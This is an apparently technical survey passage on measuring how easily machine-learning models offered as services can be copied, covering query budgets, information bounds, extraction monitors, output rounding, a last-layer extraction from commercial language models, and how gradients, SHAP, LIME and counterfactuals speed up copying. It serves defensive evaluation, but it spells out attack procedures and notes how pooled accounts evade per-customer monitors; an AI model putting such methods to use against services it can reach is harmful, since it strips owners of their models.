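One way to adjust a query count for model size is to divide it by the number of parameters, which gives **queries per parameter**. For the bank's model this is exactly one, and its meaning is clear because each parameter is an unknown to solve for. The measure is less useful for comparing different types of model. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a softmax regression with 530 parameters, trained on the same census data as the neural network in the first table. Both copies reached 99.96% fidelity on test data, but the regression took 265 queries, or half a query per parameter, and the network took five per parameter. Dividing by the number of parameters reduced the difference in queries from 42-fold to tenfold.

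Parameter counts can also mislead because many networks have more parameters than their behaviour requires. An owner could double a network's parameter count by adding units that have no effect on its output. Copying the network would take the same number of queries, but the number per parameter would halve.

**Dividing the number of queries by the size of the training set** avoids this problem. Oliynyk and colleagues calculated this ratio for the papers they reviewed. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while attacks with artificial images and millions of queries used at least 100. The ratio gives a rough idea of the attacker's effort compared with the owner's, but it is misleading for the bank. Copying the bank's model takes 21 queries whatever the size of the training set, so the ratio would be a thousand times lower if the bank had trained on a million records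 instead of a thousand, even though the model would be equally exposed.

**Money** is easier for an owner to interpret. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on its service cost between 3 and 15 cents each. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list a price five times as high for Microsoft's service, so the same attack on an identical model there would have cost five times as much. The cost therefore depends on the price list as well as the model. It also leaves out the attacker's other expenses, such as computing time and the search for a suitable architecture. The 41,216 queries Tramèr and colleagues used to copy the face-recognition model would have taken under an hour, but computing the copy took ten hours.

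Whether a copy takes too many queries to be worthwhile depends on the attacker's alternatives, such as paying for the service. One of the decision trees on BigML took 1,150 queries to copy, so anyone who wanted more predictions than that would save on fees by copying it. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether label-only attacks on neural networks would be cheaper than paying for predictions, even if more queries improved the copies.

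The thief could also train a model independently. Oliynyk and colleagues consider the cost of creating a model from scratch an open question, but an owner at least knows what its own model cost. A tester can also plot a second curve for a control model trained without the target's answers. The gap between the curves shows how much those answers contributed at each query budget. An independently trained model can't replace a copy for reconnaissance.

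*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) suggests that the gap is often small. It compares attacks that supposedly copy complex models in one or two thousand queries with the less impressive results of active learning, and concludes that most of the reported success comes from data the attacker already had. This explanation fits one of its examples poorly. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a neural network used random queries and no training data, but it received five precise probabilities per query, whereas an active learner usually receives one label. The argument is more convincing for attackers who start with plenty of realistic data, and for them a low query count may reveal little about the target.

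### What an owner can measure before release

An owner can run these attacks without paying fees or evading limits. The test should use the interface that customers will have and a fidelity threshold based on the harm the owner fears. The owner then runs several kinds of attack at a series of increasing query budgets, repeats each one, and counts every query. Plotting the highest fidelity that any attack reliably reaches at each budget gives a combined curve. The budget at which this curve crosses the threshold is the measured number of queries needed to copy the model.

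This number of queries is an upper bound on what the most efficient attack needs. If one attack reaches 99% fidelity with 10,000 queries, another that the owner didn't try might need far fewer. An attacker may also want only part of the model. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Okada and colleagues in which surrogates that copied only some of a classifier's classes scored higher than full copies made with the same budget.

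The bound can fall quickly. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining attack was a reasonable way to test a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues reran it on a model trained on census data, it needed 10,901 queries to produce a copy with 96.98% test accuracy. Their own attack reached 98.2% with 48 queries. It used a local surrogate model to choose each query instead of searching for the boundary with queries to the target. On three other datasets, it used 5 to 11 times fewer queries, but its copies were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, so part of that saving may have come from stopping at a lower accuracy.

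When every attack fails, the owner has no upper bound on the number of queries needed to copy the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a defence that answers each query with a slightly different model, drawn at random from a group of accurate ones. It defeated the most query-efficient attacks, which choose inputs close to the decision boundary, where the answers were little better than random. An owner who had tested only those attacks might have concluded that the model was safe. But a simpler attack, which sends random inputs and averages the answers, made a rough copy, with an error of about 0.1, in at most 10,000 queries. Reducing the error to about 0.001 took some ten million queries, which would cost $1,000 at Amazon's price.

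## How much information each answer gives away

Measuring by experiment how easily a model can be copied requires running many attacks, and the result covers only the attacks that the owner tried. Several researchers have instead scored the model's answers by estimating how much information each one gives an attacker. The simplest score is a count of bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

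A label from ten classes carries at most log₂(10) bits, or about 3.32. Suppose a model takes up 8 million bits, which is 250,000 weights of 32 bits each. An attacker who receives q labels can see at most 10^q different sequences of answers, so q labels can single out at most 10^q models. Telling apart every possible setting of 8 million bits therefore takes at least

8,000,000 / 3.32 ≈ 2.4 million labels

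however cleverly the attacker chooses the queries. The minimum depends on the output interface. If the service returns ten probabilities of 32 bits each, an answer can carry up to 320 bits and the minimum falls to 25,000 queries. An explanation returned with the answer would lower it again.

Most answers carry less than the maximum. If a fraud detector labels 95% of transactions as legitimate, its labels carry only 0.29 bits each on average, and an answer that the attacker could have predicted carries none. In the earlier example of a hidden threshold, picking one of 1,000 intervals takes about ten bits. Halving the interval needed so few queries because every answer gave a full bit, whereas nearly all the answers to random inputs are predictable.

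### Why the bound does not predict fidelity

The figure of 2.4 million labels applies to identifying a model exactly, and a useful copy needs far fewer. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using 8,000 labels, which carry at most 26,600 bits. The copy agreed with the target on 92.2% of test images. The target was a ResNet-34, a standard image network with roughly 21 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the counting bound for identifying it exactly would be about 200 million labels.

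The labels were only part of the information that went into the copy. The attacker also trained it on 8,000 realistic images without labels, and two good classifiers of the same photographs agree on most of them anyway. Another attack in the same experiments received more bits, from 9,000 labels on realistic images, but it used no unlabelled images and produced a worse copy, which reached only 66.0%.

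In principle, the counting argument also works for approximate copies. This means grouping possible models that agree on, say, 99.9% of inputs, then counting the groups. For the hidden threshold there are 1,000 groups. Counting the groups for a deep network is much harder, and the result would depend on which inputs the owner cares about.

### Extraction status for decision trees

Kesarwani and colleagues designed two measures for a monitor that tracks each customer's queries and the model's answers. Each gives a percentage, called the extraction status, and the monitor warns the model's owner when that percentage passes a threshold. The monitor has no access to the customer's surrogate, so it has to estimate what the customer could have learned.

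One measure uses information gain, the amount by which a decision tree reduces uncertainty about a set of labels. The owner supplies a validation set of labelled records that resemble the training data. The monitor then takes five steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of the validation labels, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of records in class i.
2. Train a tree on the customer's queries and answers.
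3. Sort the validation records into the leaves of that tree and calculate the entropy of the true labels in each leaf.
4. Average the leaf entropies, weighted by the number of records, and subtract the result from the entropy in step 1. This is the tree's information gain.
5. Divide by the information gain of the owner's tree on the same records, and multiply by 100.

Suppose the validation set has 50 approved and 50 rejected loan applications, so its entropy is 1 bit. The monitor's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50, each with 40 applications of one class and 10 of the other. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.72, so the gain is 0.28. If each leaf of the owner's tree has 48 of one class and 2 of the other, its gain is 0.76 and the extraction status is 0.28/0.76, or 37%. But if each leaf predicts its more common class, the two trees agree on at least 76 of the 100 applications, so an owner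 who read 37% as a fidelity score would badly underestimate how closely the copy matches the owner's tree.

This score measures how well the customer's data separates the validation labels, and it reflects the owner's model only indirectly. The calculation ignores what each leaf predicts. A tree with very many leaves could score above 100%, because a leaf that holds a single validation record has zero entropy.

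The other measure, coverage, estimates how much of the input space the customer has explored. To calculate it, the monitor needs the leaf of the owner's tree that each query reached, the total volume of each class's leaves, and each class's share of the training data. For every leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature among the customer's queries that reached it. Multiplying these ranges gives the volume of a box inside the leaf. The monitor adds up the box volumes for each class, divides by the total volume of that class's leaves, and averages the results, weighting each class by its share of the training data.

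For example, suppose approvals fill the left half of a square with sides of length 1. A customer's queries there span 0.3 in one direction and 0.6 in the other, so the box around them has an area of 0.18, which is 36% of the approval region's area of 0.5. If the customer has also covered 48% of the rejection region, and 90% of the training records are approvals, the extraction status is 0.9 × 36% + 0.1 × 48% = 37.2%.

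The box is a reasonable estimate if the service tells customers which leaf they reached, because every point between two points in the same leaf is also in that leaf. But the share of the volume it covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. A customer whose queries span 90% of the range of each of 20 features would cover only 12% of the volume. Coverage also can't be measured this way for categories such as occupation, which have no volume.

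Kesarwani and colleagues tested both measures by simulating attacks on trees hosted by BigML and comparing the scores with the surrogate's agreement with the target on test data. Early in Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which works out one leaf at a time, the information-gain score was higher than the agreement, but it matched better after more queries. The coverage score followed agreement more closely, both for that attack and for random queries. The team also simulated ten customers attacking at once. After 1,000 queries each, the extraction status was 28% for a single customer and 69% for five who pooled their answers, so scoring each account separately could hide most of what a group has learned.

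### Extraction status from the training data

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, wanted a score that would work for any type of model. They kept the weighting by class but replaced the volumes with a comparison between the customer's queries and the training data. The monitor joins each query and its answer into a single row, u, and calculates

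I(u) = PCC(D, u) × I(D) − PCC(Q, u) × I(Q)

D is the training data, and Q is the customer's earlier queries and answers. PCC is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. I(D) and I(Q) are the amounts of information in the two datasets, measured by the entropy of their features. Subtracting the second term avoids counting the same information twice. The monitor adds up I(u) for each class, divides each total by the information in that class's training records, and takes the average weighted by class.

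The correlation is a crude measure of shared information. The rows (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have a correlation of 1, although they could describe very different customers. The score also ignores the model's complexity, and Yan and colleagues present this as an advantage. A deep network trained on the same records as the bank's 20-feature logistic regression would get a similar score if it gave similar answers to the same 21 queries. Those answers could reveal the whole regression but very little of the network.

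Their evidence comes from their own attack, which repeats each query many times to average out any noise the service adds. When the copy of a spam filter agreed with the original on 69.90% of test e-mails, their score was 60.74% and Kesarwani and colleagues' tree-based score was 29.47%. When agreement reached 89.94%, the scores were 82.38% and 60.04%.

The newer score was closer to agreement both times, but that closeness is a doubtful test of a score. With two possible labels, a surrogate that always gives the target's more common answer agrees with the target at least half the time, while extraction status starts at zero. Yan and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of the maximum leakage, yet both values were lower than the agreement their attack achieved, so either the score is not a maximum or the two percentages measure different things.

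### Privacy cost per query

Dziedzic and colleagues borrowed their score from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a system's outputs reveal about any single training record. The owner divides the training data into parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. For every query, the teachers vote on the label, and the owner calculates the probability that random noise added to the vote counts would change the winner:

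½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for each of the other classes, σ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls rapidly towards zero. With 50 teachers and σ = 2, the settings used for CIFAR-10, a vote of 30 to 20 gives a probability of about 0.02%, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 24%. The higher the probability, the greater the query's privacy loss. The owner adds up the privacy loss from each customer's queries.

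In the proposed defence, customers must solve a computing puzzle before they see an answer, and the puzzle gets harder if their total cost rises faster than an ordinary customer's would. It slowed simulated ordinary customers by less than a factor of two and some attackers by more than a factor of 100. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Attacker's inputs | Queries | Total privacy cost | Cost per query | Fidelity |
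|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images, plus unlabelled ones | 8,000 | 22,378 | 2.8 | 92.2% |
| Realistic images | 9,000 | 25,147 | 2.8 | 66.0% |
| A few realistic images, altered repeatedly | 9,000 | 25,574 | 2.8 | 31.1% |
| Photographs of other objects | 9,000 | 29,584 | 3.3 | 64.2% |
| Photographs of other objects | 30,000 | 98,355 | 3.3 | 88.7% |
| Artificial images | 20 million | 71.4 million | 3.6 | 88.0% |

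The attack with the lowest score produced the best copy, and the puzzles lengthened its querying time by only about a quarter. The score per query hardly varied, so the total score is not much more informative than a count of queries. On two easier datasets, however, unfamiliar images scored about twice as high per query as realistic ones. The score is therefore more useful for recognising attackers who lack realistic data than for estimating how much an attacker has copied.

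This is because the score concerns the training data. If the bank trained its logistic regression on a million records, no single record would have much influence, the teachers would nearly always agree, and most queries would add very little to the score, but twenty-one precise answers would still reveal the whole model. The score also depends on the teachers' votes rather than on what the service returns, so an owner can't use it to decide whether to offer probabilities or only labels.

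### Running a live monitor before release

An owner can run all of these monitors before release by feeding them simulated queries, which is how their developers tested them. The information-gain measure needs a validation set, the coverage measure needs the structure of the tree, and Yan and colleagues' score needs the training data. Computing the privacy cost requires training many extra models; Dziedzic and colleagues used between 50 and 250.

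An owner who has simulated an attacker's queries can also train a surrogate on the answers and measure its fidelity directly. A monitor's score is useful before release only if it takes much less computation than this and ranks the options in the same order as measured fidelity. The privacy cost does not rank them in that order. The published tests of extraction status mostly track the copying of one model as queries accumulate, so they don't establish whether the score would correctly rank two models or two interfaces.

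Some monitors are harder to use before deployment because they depend on past traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that compares the meanings of a batch of queries with those of earlier queries from ordinary customers. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch containing only attack queries. A new service has no earlier queries, so its owner would have to guess what ordinary customers will send. The detector also does not use the answers, so its score measures how unusual the queries are, not how much the answers reveal.

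### A limit on recovering the original answers

A service can alter its probabilities before returning them. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, used information theory to limit how well any attacker could undo such changes. For a single number, their bound is

average squared error ≥ e^(2h) / (2πe)

where h is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the original number once the attacker has seen the altered one. If a service rounds a probability to two decimal places, and all values in the 0.01-wide range are equally likely, then e^h is 0.01. The attacker's typical error is then at least 0.0024. Guessing the middle of the range gives 0.0029, so the bound is fairly tight. Rounding to one decimal place makes both figures ten times larger.

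The bound applies to information about the target's exact outputs for the inputs that the attacker sent. An owner who can estimate how those outputs vary can apply it before release, but it does not limit fidelity, because a surrogate can learn the right label without learning the right probability. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested their defence by attacking it. The defence groups similar lists of probabilities that have the same most likely class and returns one representative list for the whole group. The table gives the highest fidelity that any of their attacks reached on three image classifiers.

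| What the service returned | Caltech256 (objects) | CUB200 (birds) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 87.94% | 79.67% | 72.05% |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | 86.16% | 72.52% | 70.70% |
| Representative list for each group | 79.05% | 59.27% | 64.18% |
| Label only | 78.39% | 57.59% | 65.67% |

The number of bits in an answer again predicts fidelity poorly. A label carries at most 8 bits for the 256 object classes and 7.6 bits for the 200 bird species, but returning only the label, without the probabilities, lowered fidelity by about 10 percentage points for objects and 22 for birds.

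Information theory gives the owner one reliable rule: adding to an answer can't make a model harder to copy, because an attacker can always ignore the addition. On CIFAR-100, the best copy made from the representative lists scored 64.18%, slightly worse than the 65.67% reached with labels alone, even though the lists include the label. This gap reflects the attacks that the team happened to run. An attacker who received the lists could keep only the labels and run the label-only attack, so the owner should treat 65.67% as the more realistic figure for the lists too.

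Other theorists have taken the attacker's learning algorithm into account. *Model Privacy* (2025) considers four such algorithms, including nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks, and compares how well several defences protect against them with how much less useful the defences make the answers. It also assesses what the defences guarantee in the worst case, when the owner doesn't know the attacker's strategy.

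### When the output format fixes what can be recovered

For some language models, the format of the answers determined which part of the model an attacker could recover. The last layer of such a model turns an internal list of a few thousand numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Because there are far more scores than internal numbers, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the width and the last layer's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this pattern to extract parameters from commercial models, with OpenAI's permission.

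Researchers recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The recovered weights were nearly exact, apart from a change of coordinates that no attacker could resolve because it has no effect on the output. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also deleted the data from the attack.

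The attack relied on two optional features, one that showed customers the probabilities of likely tokens and one that let them raise or lower a token's score. It was about ten times cheaper when customers could use both at once. After the team told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

In this case, precise information about the weights did not provide a working copy. A last layer can't produce outputs without the rest of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. The CIFAR-10 copy described earlier reached 92.2% fidelity without any attempt to recover the target's weights. A score based on recovered parameters would therefore rank the two attacks in the opposite order from a score based on behaviour.

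Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the outputs don't contain the necessary information. In one small artificial network, inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of a deeper layer could change without affecting any output. This is a toy example by a single independent researcher, and the share could be much smaller in a real language model, whose inputs are more varied. Even a share that large would not stop an attacker from copying the model's behaviour, because the attacker doesn't need weights that never affect an answer.

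## What explanations add to extraction risk

An explanation comes on top of the model's answer, so it can't make the model harder to copy. How much easier it makes copying depends on the type of explanation and on what the attacker could have worked out without it. Explanations can also help an attacker find out whether a record was in the training data, which is a separate risk.

### What each type of explanation reveals

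Copying the bank's logistic regression from the earlier example takes 21 queries if the service returns precise probabilities, and about 400 if it returns only labels.

If the service also returns the input gradient, the attacker needs one query instead of 21 to copy the model. Each entry of the gradient is a feature's weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the returned probability. When every feature was zero, the bank's model returned 0.2689, so p(1 − p) is 0.1966. If the first entry of the gradient is 0.2949, the first weight is 0.2949 / 0.1966, or 1.5. The same division gives the other 19 weights, and the probability gives the constant.

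SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. For some simple models this reveals almost as much as a gradient. Suppose the bank's service explains the log-odds, calculates the SHAP values exactly, and treats the features as independent. Each feature's share is then its weight multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. The attacker doesn't know the averages, but they cancel out when the attacker subtracts the shares for one applicant from those for another:

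φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)

The explanations for two applicants who differ in every feature therefore reveal all the weights. Complex models have no such formula, and an attacker may learn little more than which features mattered most for a particular input.

LIME, another attribution method, makes altered copies of an input, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature in tabular data into four bins. An applicant might learn from an explanation that an income between $32,000 and $45,000 counted against their loan application. An attacker could use the same explanation to learn that income matters and to get two income values to try next.

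The nearest counterfactual to an input is a point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, and about 20 such points could replace the 400 label-only queries. One is enough if the boundary is flat, the service measures straight-line distance, and the features can take any value. The shortest path from the input to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the path gives the boundary's orientation.

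### Marginal leakage and query savings

Marginal leakage is the extra success an attacker gets from the explanation alone. Oksuz and colleagues define it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a score such as fidelity, A is the attack, o is the prediction output, and e is the explanation. K is whatever else the attacker knows, and Q is the query budget. Everything except e must be the same in both terms. The tester can also fix the fidelity, φ, and compare the numbers of queries needed to reach it:

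query savings = Q(φ) without explanations / Q(φ) with explanations

Both measures come from the same pair of extraction curves. Here is an invented example, in which a tester runs one attack on a loan model with and without counterfactuals and averages ten runs at each budget:

| Queries | Fidelity without counterfactuals | Fidelity with counterfactuals | Marginal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
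| 500 | 84% | 91% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 88% | 93% | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 91% | 94% | 3 points |
| 4,000 | 93% | 95% | 2 points |

With 500 queries, the marginal leakage is 91 − 84, or 7 percentage points. To reach 91% fidelity, the attacker needs 2,000 queries without counterfactuals and 500 with them, so the query savings are fourfold. They are also fourfold at 88% and 93%, although the marginal leakage falls from 10 points to 2 as the number of queries grows. An owner who tested only with 4,000 queries might conclude that counterfactuals hardly matter, even though they let an attacker reach the same fidelity with a quarter of the queries. The two-point difference could also be due to chance if the ten runs varied by several points.

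Published results often can't be used for this calculation. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction, and found that many also changed something else, such as how the attacker chose queries or the surrogate's architecture. They consider one attack on image classifiers, called DTMEA, a cleaner test because it used the same design with and without explanations. Explanations added 1.25 percentage points of accuracy for handwritten digits, 1.53 for clothing images, 9.25 for CIFAR-10 and 7.45 for CIFAR-100. The gains for digits and clothing may be smaller partly because surrogates for these easier tasks had less room to improve.

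### Gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that gradients can reveal an entire neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Like Jagielski and colleagues' attack, theirs searches along a line for the points where a unit switches on or off:

1. Pick a random line and request gradients at points along it. The gradient stays the same until a unit switches.
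2. If two points have different gradients, keep halving the distance between them until they are very close together. Probably only one unit switches between them.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The result is the list of weights going into that unit, multiplied by the weight coming out of it, except that the sign is unknown.
4. Repeat this for every unit, then use a few more queries to set up linear equations that determine the signs.

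Jagielski and colleagues needed separate queries to measure the slope in each input direction, whereas a gradient gives all the slopes at once. For a network with h hidden units, Milli and colleagues prove that their attack needs at most a constant multiple of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features, d.

The proof applies to networks without bias terms and requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than input features. Within those limits, hardly any attack could use fewer queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, and each gradient contains 784 numbers, so an attacker needs about 100 gradients to receive that many numbers. An attacker who receives one number per query needs about 78,500 queries.

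Milli and colleagues also tested a more general attack, which trains a surrogate to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. They compared it with training on the outputs alone, using the same kind of surrogate and the same pool of 10,000 realistic images:

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer digit classifier | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
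| The same type of network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

A convolutional network is a standard design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. For two larger networks of this kind, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. The savings seemed to depend on how complex the model was rather than how hard the task was, since they were about a hundredfold for the small convolutional network on both tasks.

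The savings from gradients also depended on the attacker's surrogate model and the query inputs. Gradients still gave a tenfold saving when the attacker copied a ResNet-18 with a VGG11, but they helped very little when the attacker copied a VGG11 with a ResNet-18. On the digit classifiers, the savings were larger with random noise as input than with real images. Ten noise queries with gradients produced a copy of the convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 without gradients produced one that was 71% accurate. All of these scores measure task accuracy, so they don't show how many of the target's mistakes the copies reproduced.

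Gradients can be especially useful in data-free extraction, where the attacker trains a second network to generate inputs that better improve the surrogate. This training requires knowing how the target's answer would change if an input changed slightly. The attacker normally estimates this with many extra queries, but a gradient gives it directly.

The MEGEX attack uses gradients in this way. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, an earlier attack without explanations needed 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81.13% accuracy, while MEGEX needed 2.5 million, one-eighth as many. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%, so the marginal leakage at that budget was 10.48 percentage points. At Amazon's 2016 price, MEGEX would reduce the cost of the 81.13% copy from $2,000 to $250. Oksuz and colleagues point out that even 2.5 million queries is a large number, so the result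 doesn't mean that anyone could cheaply copy a model from a service that returns gradients.

Services often process gradients to make them easier to read. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an input, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients in their attack. *MEGEX*, by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, extended the data-free attack to Integrated Gradients. Oksuz and colleagues report that both kinds of processed gradient helped this attack on clothing images and house numbers but were less effective on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because Milli and colleagues' attacker already had realistic images, while MEGEX relies on the gradients to create its inputs. An owner can't assume that smoothing protects a model, and would have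 to test the model against attackers with and without realistic images.

### Counterfactuals

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied small neural networks trained on tabular data. One network predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each query, the attacker received the prediction and one counterfactual, and added both to the surrogate's training data. The attacker could send all the queries in a single batch because none depended on earlier answers.

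The attacker's knowledge of the data made a considerable difference. Some attackers had real census records. Others knew only how common each value of each feature was, and made up records to match, while the rest drew every value at random from its whole range. These are the fidelity scores when the attacker knew the target's architecture and the service used the training data to create its explanations:

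| Attacker's inputs | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 89.02% | 92.06% | 93.21% | 94.22% |
| Made-up records with realistic values for each feature | 86.19% | 89.05% | 91.70% | 92.95% |
| Random values | 82.30% | 83.28% | 84.46% | 85.06% |

An attacker who knew nothing about how people's features, such as age and marital status, relate to each other could therefore make a copy with about 93% fidelity using 1,000 queries. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. Returning three, five or seven counterfactuals per query instead of one raised fidelity further.

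It is less clear how much of this success came from the counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a surrogate without explanations, on the target's predictions for 8,059 real records. It reached 81.28% fidelity, almost 13 percentage points less than the surrogate trained with counterfactuals, despite using eight times as many queries. But its task accuracy was 76.06%, and about 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a surrogate that predicted this income range for everyone would have been just as accurate. Likewise, the comparison surrogate for credit-card customers was 77.86% accurate, and about 78% of those customers did not default.

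In a third test, on criminal records, letting the comparison attacker choose from several architectures raised its fidelity from 71.42% to 85.04% without extra queries. A better-trained surrogate might therefore have closed much of the gap.

Counterfactuals may also help by balancing the training data. Every record comes with a counterfactual that received the opposite prediction, so the surrogate is trained on equal numbers of both classes. Aïvodji and colleagues present this as a strength of their attack. To isolate the effect of balance, a tester could give the attacker without explanations an equal number of records from each class. If that attacker then did as well as the one with counterfactuals, the benefit would have come from the balance rather than from information about the boundary's location.

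Their counterfactuals were not always close to the boundary either. In one example, the model predicted that a 33-year-old professional earned no more than $50,000. The service suggested that she would have been in the higher group with a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and one hour less work a week. Two records that far apart show only that the model's answer changes somewhere between them.

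Exact counterfactuals are much more revealing, and Khouna and colleagues used them to reconstruct decision trees exactly. Suppose a small tree approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least $30,000 and their debt is below $10,000. The attacker asks about an applicant who would be approved, and the nearest counterfactual has a debt of exactly $10,000, which reveals one of the tree's tests. The attacker splits the input space at that value and makes a separate request in each part.

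Above $10,000 of debt, the service finds no applicant with a different decision, so the attacker is finished with that part. Below $10,000, the next counterfactual reveals the income test, and the attacker splits that part in two. Two more requests confirm that each new part contains only one decision. In total, five requests recover both tests and prove that no others affect the tree's answers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack often needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack on trees.

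The attack relies on asking for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region, such as among applicants with less than $10,000 of debt. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that real explanation services rarely offer this. A service that lets customers set a permitted range for every feature would come close to offering it, so the owner of a tree-based model should check whether its explanation tool has this option.

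### Attributions that an attacker can replace

*CUTPURSE* is the most careful test so far of what LIME and SHAP contribute to an extraction attack. Magara and colleagues started with AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday. In AUTOLYCUS, the attacker begins with one known input per class if the service uses LIME, or five if it uses SHAP. The attacker requests an explanation for each input, changes its most important features one at a time, queries the altered inputs, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on all the recorded answers.

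AUTOLYCUS made close copies of several simple models. It needed only 100 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on breast-cancer data. The published evaluation didn't separate the contribution of the explanations from that of the search method. For each group of repeated training runs, it also reported the surrogate that agreed most with the target on the test data, but a real attacker wouldn't have that score to choose by. Magara and colleagues reported the average instead.

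The experiments on AUTOLYCUS used six datasets and five types of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple probability model), k-nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, the target model was retrained on ten different splits of the data. Parts of AUTOLYCUS were then changed one at a time.

The team first replaced the most important features with randomly chosen ones, which should have lowered fidelity if the rankings were useful. On average, compared with random choice, SHAP rankings changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and LIME rankings by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). Individual results varied widely. SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms, but lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression trained on the same data. The team found no rule for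 predicting for which models the rankings would raise fidelity.

The bin edges in LIME's explanations did help the attack. One version placed new queries one unit away from a feature's current value, and the other placed them one unit beyond the edges of the feature's bin. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average. The largest gain was 40.9 points, for a logistic regression that chose suitable crops from soil and weather measurements. Some of this gain may have come from moving further from the current value. One unit is a tiny change in rainfall measured in millimetres, so the version without bin edges may hardly have explored some features.

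However, LIME's default bins depend only on the data, not the model. The edges are at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them independently. Magara and colleagues repeated the attack with edges calculated from the attacker's own data, in the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped. The attacker's edges did better than the service's by an average of 0.71 points, though the difference could be due to chance. For the crop model, edges calculated from only one input per class gave a gain of 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 from the service's edges.

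The team then compared several complete attacks on all 30 combinations:

| Attack | What it uses from the explanation | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | Nothing | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Rankings | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Rankings and bin edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | Nothing | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% |

CUTPURSE, the team's own attack, uses the attacker's bin edges, generates more varied inputs, and searches between inputs with different labels to find the boundary.

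These results show a weakness in marginal leakage as a measure. The explanations appear to add 7.5 points when the baseline is the simplest attack, but −0.5 points when the baseline is an attacker who calculates bin edges independently. The attacker's data and query budget are the same in both comparisons, and only the attack without explanations is better in the second. An owner should therefore compare the best attack that can use explanations with the best attack that can't. That difference can't be negative, because an attacker who receives explanations can always ignore them. By that standard, the attacks in the table provide no evidence that LIME's explanations added anything on average.

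Withholding the bin edges would also have given an owner false confidence. It reduced AUTOLYCUS's fidelity on the crop model from 80.4% to 39.5%, but CUTPURSE reached 91.6% on the same model without requesting any explanations.

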